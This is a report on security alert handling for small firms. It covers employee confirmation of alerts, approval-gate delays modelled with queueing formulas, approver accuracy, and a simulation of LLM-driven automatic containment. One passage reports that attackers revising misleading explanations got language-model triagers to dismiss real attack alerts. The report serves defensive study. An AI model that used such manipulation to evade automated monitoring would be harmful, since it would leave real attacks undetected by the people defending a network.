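The person who knows most about an alert is often the employee whose account or computer caused it. Slack's *Distributed Security Alerting* describes how, when the company's monitoring system detected an unusual command on a server, a chat program asked the employee whether they had run it. If they said yes, the alert usually closed. If they said no or didn't answer within a few minutes, it went to the security team. Alerts about some actions went to the team whatever the employee said.

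The simplest version fails if an attacker has taken over the employee's chat account, because the attacker can answer yes and close the alert about their own attack. Slack therefore also required the employee to confirm through a request sent to their phone. An attacker could type the reply but couldn't complete it without the phone, and deleting the message sent the alert to the security team.

Dropbox's *Meet Securitybot* describes a similar system that the company built after reading about Slack's. Contacting employees by hand had been one of the slowest parts of the security team's work, and some alerts got no follow-up. The program collected employees' answers for the team to review and notified the team immediately when an employee denied the activity. It also paused questions about repeated use of the same command, because three uses in a row were probably by the same person. The pause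 spares employees constant questions, but an attacker could run the same command during it without triggering one.

Neither company says how much time it saved or how many attacks it caught, but the time saved could be useful to a small team. If an employee can answer in two minutes and an administrator needs 15, asking the employee first about 100 alerts a year could save the administrators up to 25 hours. Elastic sends alerts to employees for the same reason and presents this as a way to manage without a traditional SOC.

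The method works particularly well for suspicious sign-ins at night. An administrator who doesn't respond at 3 a.m. is probably just asleep, but an employee who has really just signed in from a new city is awake and holding a device. If the employee doesn't respond, that suggests someone else signed in, and the software could then end the session without waking anybody. A phone app or scheduled job can also sign in while its owner sleeps, so the firm should exclude known background activity.

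The method could do harm in the case of the password stealer. The employee downloaded the free program and ran it on purpose, so they could truthfully answer yes to "Did you start this program?" and confirm on their own phone. They couldn't know that it also copied their passwords. The firm should use the employee's answer to establish whether a person meant to do something, such as sign in or run an administrative command, and never to decide whether a file is safe.

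Employees who receive many phone confirmation requests may approve them out of habit, as developers do with their coding agents' commands. A small firm also has no security team to take over unanswered alerts, so it still needs a rule for what happens when no one responds in time.

### The work before and after the first alert

Every arrangement needs setup and upkeep. Huntress estimates that a team can launch simple playbooks in a few days, but that a complete automation programme takes weeks or months to build and then needs constant maintenance. Huntress sells a service that spares customers this work, so it has a reason to emphasise the effort. A small firm can stay near the lower end of that range by automating only one or two actions.

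The next table gives invented but plausible figures for a single playbook that isolates employees' laptops without asking.

| Task | Hours in the first year |
|---|---|
| Write the playbook and connect it to the firm's other tools | 24 |
| Test it with harmless alerts, including some at night, and fix what fails | 12 |
| Add and remove exclusions, one hour a month | 12 |
| Audit settings, permissions and contact details, three hours a quarter | 12 |
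| Read the list of automated actions for 10 minutes every working morning | 42 |

The work takes 102 hours in total, or about 6% of one person's working year, and costs roughly $7,500. Reading the list takes the most time. It is also the easiest task to skip, because on most mornings nothing will be wrong.

An approval gate would save much of that reading, but staff would have to answer approval requests instead. Three requests a week take 39 hours a year, almost the same as the 42 hours for the morning list. However, an administrator can read the list at 8 a.m., while some of the requests arrive in the middle of the night.

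Upkeep differs too. If the tool acts before anyone approves, the firm has to be more careful about exclusions, since each one it forgets may cut off a colleague's access. Requiring approval first means keeping the list of approvers current. When an administrator leaves, somebody has to remove their right to approve, give it to another person and check that the new approver's button works.

Buying MDR reduces this work but doesn't eliminate it. Sophos requires customers to install its software on at least 80% of their licensed devices, connect their other systems and deal promptly with the compromises it reports. Sophos checks the configuration for weaknesses within 30 days of setup, but the customer may have to make any changes needed.

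Customers must also name at least two contacts who have the authority to approve actions, and keep their details up to date. Sophos takes no responsibility for delays caused by an old phone number. In Collaborate, an old number could leave an infected laptop online all night. With the option switched on, Sophos could instead isolate the order server without speaking to anyone at the firm.

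## When approval delays cancel the benefit of automation

Software may detect an attack within seconds, but that speed is wasted if nobody approves the response until Monday. An approval step can cancel the benefit of automation when nobody is available to answer, when requests arrive faster than the approver can review them, or when the approver makes the wrong decision. A small team can estimate each of these problems with simple arithmetic to find out which one it has to fix.

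Human decisions and approval steps typically take up most of the total response time, according to *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026). The system described in the paper uses language models to work out what happened in a malware incident, which takes one or two minutes with a cloud model.

### When nobody is there

Suppose a firm's only approver works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday, and requests arrive evenly through the week. The approver is away for four 16-hour nights and one 64-hour weekend, which is 128 of the week's 168 hours.

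A request that arrives during an absence waits for half of it on average, so 8 hours on a weeknight and 32 hours at the weekend. The four nights add up to 64 hours, the same as the weekend, so half of the out-of-hours requests fall in each. The average out-of-hours wait is therefore

(4 × 16² + 64²) / (2 × 128) = 20 hours

Requests that arrive during office hours don't have to wait for the office to open. Including them lowers the average wait to 20 × 128 / 168, or 15.2 hours.

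*The M/G/1 priority system*, a set of lecture notes from Eindhoven University of Technology, uses the same formula for the time left on a job a machine has already started. The formula squares the length of each absence, so long absences add much more to the average wait than short ones. The weekend makes up half of the approver's time away but accounts for 80% of the waiting. If the approver takes a week off and nobody covers, the absence lasts 232 hours, and a request that arrives during it waits almost five days on average.

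The table shows what different working patterns would change, assuming that each extra check clears every waiting request at once.

| When someone looks at requests | Average wait, out of hours | Average wait, all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 20 hours | 15.2 hours |
| Weekdays, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. | 19.6 hours | 13.8 hours |
| Weekdays, 9 to 5, and at 9 a.m. on Saturday and Sunday | 9.5 hours | 7.2 hours |
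| The same, and at 9 p.m. every day | 5.4 hours | 4.1 hours |

Staggering shifts to cover two more hours a day hardly shortens the wait. Two quick checks at the weekend take a few minutes and cut the average by more than half. But even the last pattern leaves an out-of-hours request waiting longer than the 3.4 hours that attackers typically took to target the directory server in Sophos's cases, so occasional checks are too slow for containment.

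Responses to real attacks probably wait longer for approval than these averages, because staff set off false alarms mostly while they are at work, whereas attackers prefer the night. If real attacks arrived out of hours as often as the ransomware launches that Sophos recorded, the average wait would be about 17 hours.

A timeout shortens the wait, but requests that expire are then decided by a preset rule instead of a person. With a 10-minute limit and this approver, about three-quarters of requests would expire before anyone saw them. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, calls human review ineffective when the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone could still undo the action without greater loss, and it requires the system to refuse the action in that case. This is sensible when an agent requests a payment, because refusing leaves everything as it was, but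 refusing to isolate a laptop leaves an attacker connected to it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a better approach to threat response, in which the software has standing authorisation for actions that the organisation can reverse within a time it can tolerate. Any other action needs approval, and the software is not allowed to take it if there is no time to wait.

### When requests arrive faster than one person can review them

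During office hours, the wait depends mainly on reviewer load, which is the review time needed divided by the review time available. If a review takes 10 minutes of work and the approver has a quarter of the day free for reviews, each review takes 40 minutes of clock time. The approver can then complete 12 reviews in an eight-hour day, so six requests a day make a load of 50%.

For one approver, the standard queue formula gives the average wait before a review begins:

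wait = load × handling time / (1 − load)

Handling time here means the 40 minutes of clock time. At six requests a day, the load is 50% and the wait is 0.5 × 40 / 0.5, or 40 working minutes. At nine, the load is 75% and the wait is 120 minutes. At 11, the load is 92% and the wait is 440 minutes, so a request that arrived at 10 a.m. on Friday would reach the front of the queue at 9:20 a.m. on Monday, and the review would take another 40 minutes. At 12 or more, the queue keeps growing.

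Waits rise so steeply near full load because the approver has almost no spare time to catch up after a busy hour. *Queueing Systems* (Odoni, 2006), an MIT lecture, shows the same effect on a runway that can handle 48 aircraft movements an hour. A 1% increase in demand lengthens the average wait by 3% when demand is 30 movements an hour, and by 19% when it is 45.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that one person reviews them in order, that none expires, and that review times vary widely, with many short and a few long. It gives long-run averages, and at 11 requests a day, the queue would take weeks to build up to the 440-minute wait.

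Waits are shorter when review times vary less. If every review took exactly 10 minutes, the waits would halve. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, assumes that fraud reviews take a median of six minutes with moderate variation, though these figures have no public source. With the same amount of variation, the waits here would be 28% shorter.

Assuming that requests arrive independently is more dangerous, because an attack can trigger many at once. A firm with three requests a week has a load of 5%, and the formula gives an average wait of about two minutes. But if malware reaches ten laptops at once, the tenth request waits six hours behind the other nine. A low average load does not prevent long waits during a fast-spreading attack, so a firm should let the approver accept or refuse related requests together.

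The wait also depends heavily on the estimate of 10 minutes per review. Banstola and colleagues measured median times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes for analysts closing tickets using their AI companion. With 11 requests a day, cutting the average review to 7.6 minutes would reduce the wait from 440 minutes to about 70. At 20.6 minutes, the approver couldn't keep up with even six requests a day.

A full investigation takes even longer. In the survey for Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, thorough investigations averaged about 75 minutes, with a median near 45. The company sells AI for this work, so it benefits if manual investigation looks slow. An approver with a quarter of the day free would fall behind at two 75-minute investigations a day. An approval gate is workable for a small team only if the playbook completes most of the investigation before the approver gets the request.

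More careful reviews also lengthen the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts the time a reviewer spends on one AI draft as a delay to every other draft waiting, and recommends checking only drafts risky enough to justify that delay. At nine requests a day, spending 12 minutes on each instead of 10 would raise the average wait from two hours to more than seven.

A simple solution for a firm with three administrators is to have them share one queue of approval requests. If two of them share it and each has a quarter of the day free, the wait at 11 requests a day falls from 440 minutes to 11. If all three share it, the wait falls below two minutes. Sharing works because a request waits only when everyone sharing the queue is busy with another one.

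For the same reason, a lone approver shouldn't copy a large team's staffing target. The baseline team in *PixSim* has six analysts at 80% load. At that load, a lone approver's requests wait four times the handling time on average. The formula for several reviewers in *SARC* gives an average wait of less than half the handling time for a team of six.

Sharing the queue doesn't shorten the 40 minutes that each review takes, though. CrowdStrike found that attackers take 29 minutes on average to reach a second computer, so an approver who fits reviews around other work is too slow even with an empty queue. They have to stop other work when a request arrives. If they can always do that, handling takes 10 minutes, and at 11 requests a day the average time from request to decision is about 13 minutes. These reviews interrupt their other work for almost two hours every day.

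### Handling urgent requests first

An approver can also review urgent requests before others that are waiting. The next table applies the formulas in the Eindhoven notes to a case where three requests a day are urgent and the approver finishes the current review before starting an urgent one.

| Requests per day | Wait in order of arrival | Wait for urgent requests | Wait for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
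| 6 | 40 minutes | 27 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 9 | 120 minutes | 40 minutes | 160 minutes |
| 11 | 440 minutes | 49 minutes | 587 minutes |

Urgent requests wait much less, but the approver has no more time than before. Eindhoven University of Technology derives a conservation law showing that shortening one group's wait lengthens another's if the order of reviews doesn't depend on how long each one takes. In the table, the average wait across all requests stays at 40, 120 and 440 minutes.

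If the approver also interrupts an ordinary review whenever an urgent request arrives, the urgent ones wait only about 13 minutes, however many ordinary requests there are. The calculation assumes the approver can resume the interrupted review without losing any work, but someone halfway through a page of logs may have to start again.

Odoni gives a rule for ordering requests that minimizes the total cost of delay. The reviewer divides the cost of each minute of delay by the number of minutes the review takes, then handles the request with the highest result first. Suppose delay costs $10 a minute for a laptop that takes 10 minutes to review, and $15 a minute for a server that takes 30. The laptop scores 1 and the server 0.5, so the laptop goes first even though delay on the server costs more per minute.

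Ranking requests by priority still helps when the approver has more than they can handle. Urgent requests still get reviewed, though those at the bottom of the list may never be. This is better than making every request wait equally, provided the software has ranked them correctly. At 11 requests a day, a real attack labeled "ordinary" would wait almost ten working hours, compared with seven without priorities. An approver who uses priorities should therefore glance through the ordinary requests at least once a day.

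### When the approver decides wrongly

An overloaded approver is also likely to make more mistakes. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one. In the simulation, 57% of the dangerous actions went ahead when the software sent every action for review, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of all actions. The result depends on the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, which is plausible because Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated.

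The simple threshold for acting at once was based on an approver who is never wrong and costs nothing. A fuller rule needs four more quantities: *d*, the share of wrong actions that the approver stops; *m*, the share of right actions that they refuse; *L*, the loss if no action follows a real attack; and *R*, the cost of a review. As before, *p* is the chance that the alert is real, *C* is the cost of a wrong action, and *D* is the extra loss from waiting.

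If the software acts at once, its mistakes cost (1 − *p*)*C* on average. With a gate, the approver prevents a share *d* of that cost. In return, the firm pays for every review, loses *D* when the approver agrees to a right action after a delay, and loses *L* when they refuse one. The gate therefore pays when

(1 − *p*)*dC* > *p*[(1 − *m*)*D* + *mL*] + *R*

Suppose a wrong action costs $2,000, waiting during a real attack costs $1,000, taking no action costs $50,000 and a review costs $10. These amounts are invented. The values for an ordinary approver, *d* = 0.46 and *m* = 0.12, come from Bono's phishing trial because nobody has measured them for isolation requests.

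| Approver | *d* | *m* | The gate pays if the chance of a real attack is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 1 | 0 | 66% |
| Misses some wrong actions but never refuses a right one | 0.46 | 0 | 47% |
| Stops every wrong action but refuses some right ones | 1 | 0.12 | 22% |
| As accurate as the phishing analysts | 0.46 | 0.12 | 12% |
| Nobody answers, and the timeout rule refuses | 1 | 1 | 4% |

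Most of the loss comes from refusing correct actions. The phishing analysts refused only about one in eight, but at a loss of $50,000 each time, those refusals cost an average of $6,000 per real attack, six times as much as waiting for approval.

The last row treats an unattended gate as an approver who rejects every action at no cost. Such a gate is worth having only for alerts that are almost always false. If the action instead goes ahead after the timeout, an unattended gate stops no mistakes and delays every correct action, so by this test it is never worth having. The short pause is useful only if someone is reasonably likely to answer.

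Other accuracy estimates change the threshold but not the general result. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate incidents, estimates that experienced analysts under time pressure detect 85% to 90% of real attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. Its only stated source for these ranges is operational data from SOCs. At these rates, the gate is worthwhile below a threshold between 14% and 21%.

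A longer wait lowers the threshold too. If waiting overnight raised *D* from $1,000 to $10,000, the threshold would fall to 17% for an approver who is never wrong and 6% for one as accurate as the phishing analysts.

The cheapest improvement may be to keep a refused request open and have a colleague review it again the same day. The firm might then catch many of the wrongly refused actions before the attack does its full damage. Cutting *L* to $5,000 would raise the threshold for the ordinary approver from 12% to 38%. A refusal should therefore mean "don't isolate it yet" and should never close the alert by itself.

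By this rule, an approval gate is most valuable for noisy alerts, but those also create the most work. The poor detector described earlier raised about 100 false alerts a week for each true one. Approval would be justified for each of those alerts individually, but together they create 20 requests a working day, and one part-time approver can handle only 12. The team has to improve or switch off a detector like that, because neither automatic action nor approval will work.

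### A simulation of both policies

Canale's November 2026 study compared human review with automatic response on the same 73 simulated attacks. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under the other, a language model classified each alert first. The software immediately isolated the affected device or account if the model classified the alert as malicious with at least 80% confidence, and closed the alert if the model classified it as benign. All other alerts went to a person.

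| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Reviews per day | Wrongful actions per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 32 of 73 | 28.7 minutes | 76 | Not reported |
| Automatic containment | 17 of 73 | 8.9 minutes | 6 | 2 |

The automatic policy was faster but contained fewer attacks because the model could also dismiss alerts. When it classified a real attack as benign, no person saw the alert. The detection software missed 34 of the 73 attacks, so neither policy could contain those. Of the remaining 39, people contained 32 and the automatic policy contained 17.

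A firm can let its software act on threats immediately without also letting it dismiss alerts. The software could isolate a laptop as soon as it reaches a confident "malicious" verdict and leave every other alert for a person. Canale didn't test this combination in the comparison of response policies. It would require more than six reviews a day, but it would stop the software from dismissing alerts about real attacks, which was the main reason the automatic policy missed them.

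Raising the required confidence from 80% to 95% reduced the software's actions from 16 a day to 14, but those that wrongly hit legitimate activity only fell from two a day to 1.3. Even one such mistake a day would be too many for a small firm.

Canale also tested whether an attacker could improve the misleading explanations described earlier by revising them after seeing the model's verdict. Among attacks that a smaller model had not already dismissed, the attacker got it to dismiss 56% within eight attempts. A rule that let the model close only low-risk alerts, and only with high confidence, reduced this to 30%. A larger model dismissed 17% after one attempt and the same share after four. Text that simply ordered the models to dismiss an alert rarely worked.

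A small firm can't use the simulation to predict how many attacks it would contain. The simulated company has 200 people, infrastructure like Google's and about 49 attacks a day, far more than any real organisation of that size. Its logs are also unusually complete. The comparison comes from one simulated run, and Canale gives the human reviewer a delay but no error rate, which probably makes the human policy look better than it would be in practice.

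Staffing is the biggest problem with copying the winning policy. At 10 minutes each, 76 reviews take 12.7 hours a day. One person who did nothing else would finish 48 in an eight-hour day, and an administrator with a quarter of the day free would finish 12. A firm of 80 people would have fewer alerts, but if false alarms fell in proportion to headcount, it would still get about 13 a day, more than that administrator could review even if there were no real attacks.

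### What a team can measure in a month

A team can find its own limit by recording a few details about every approval request for a month. Most of this information is already in the software's logs, and a spreadsheet is enough for the rest.

| What to record | What the team learns |
|---|---|
| When the first alert appeared, the request went out, someone opened it, they decided, and the action took effect | Which part of the delay is longest |
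| Whether the request arrived during office hours | How much of the waiting comes from absence |
| Minutes of actual work on the review | Reviewer load, together with the time available |
| The decision, or that nobody answered | How often the timeout rule decides |
| What the alert turned out to be | *p*, and which decisions were wrong |
| Working time that employees lost to wrong actions | *C* |

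The start of the review is the hardest time to record. Banstola and colleagues could time tickets that went through their AI companion, but had to rely on analysts' own estimates for manual work. A small team can add a "start" button to the request or have the approver note when they begin. The time from start to decision also includes interruptions, so the approver should write down roughly how many minutes the review itself took.

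An average response time of eight hours could come from ten-minute responses by day and 15-hour waits at night, so the team should look at day and night separately. It should also note the longest waits, because one attack left unchecked over a weekend can do more damage than a hundred quick responses prevent.

To find the largest number of requests it can handle, the team first chooses how long a decision may take on average, including the review. The highest acceptable load is then

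1 − handling time / time limit

With a handling time of 40 minutes and a limit of two hours, the load can reach 67%, or eight requests a day. About one request in 20 will still take more than three times the average. If the handling time alone is longer than the limit, having fewer requests won't help. Either the approver has to interrupt other work or the software has to act before getting approval.

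The team can't estimate *d* and *m* quickly enough from ordinary requests, so it can borrow Bono's method of planting mistakes. It picks 20 old alerts whose causes it knows, ten harmless and ten real, and removes the outcome from each. Every alert recommends isolation, and each administrator decides whether to approve the isolation. The share of harmless alerts for which they refuse isolation estimates *d*, and the share of real alerts for which they refuse it estimates *m*. A firm with too few real alerts can ask its security provider for examples.

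The results will be rough. If one administrator refuses five of the ten harmless alerts, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. If three administrators made thirty such decisions in total and refused half, the range would narrow to between 31% and 69%. The exercise also gives little evidence about decisions made at 3 a.m.

Suppose the 80-person firm does all this and logs 12 requests in a month. Five arrive during office hours and get an answer in 13 minutes on average. Seven arrive at night or at weekends and wait 18 hours. Two of the 12 turn out to be real attacks. That puts *p* at 17%, but with so few alerts the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 48%. Because that range includes the 12% threshold, the firm can't yet say whether its approvers' judgement is worth having. But the night and weekend requests waited far too long for that judgement to matter, so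 the firm can change the rule for those hours now and keep recording daytime decisions until it has enough to tell.
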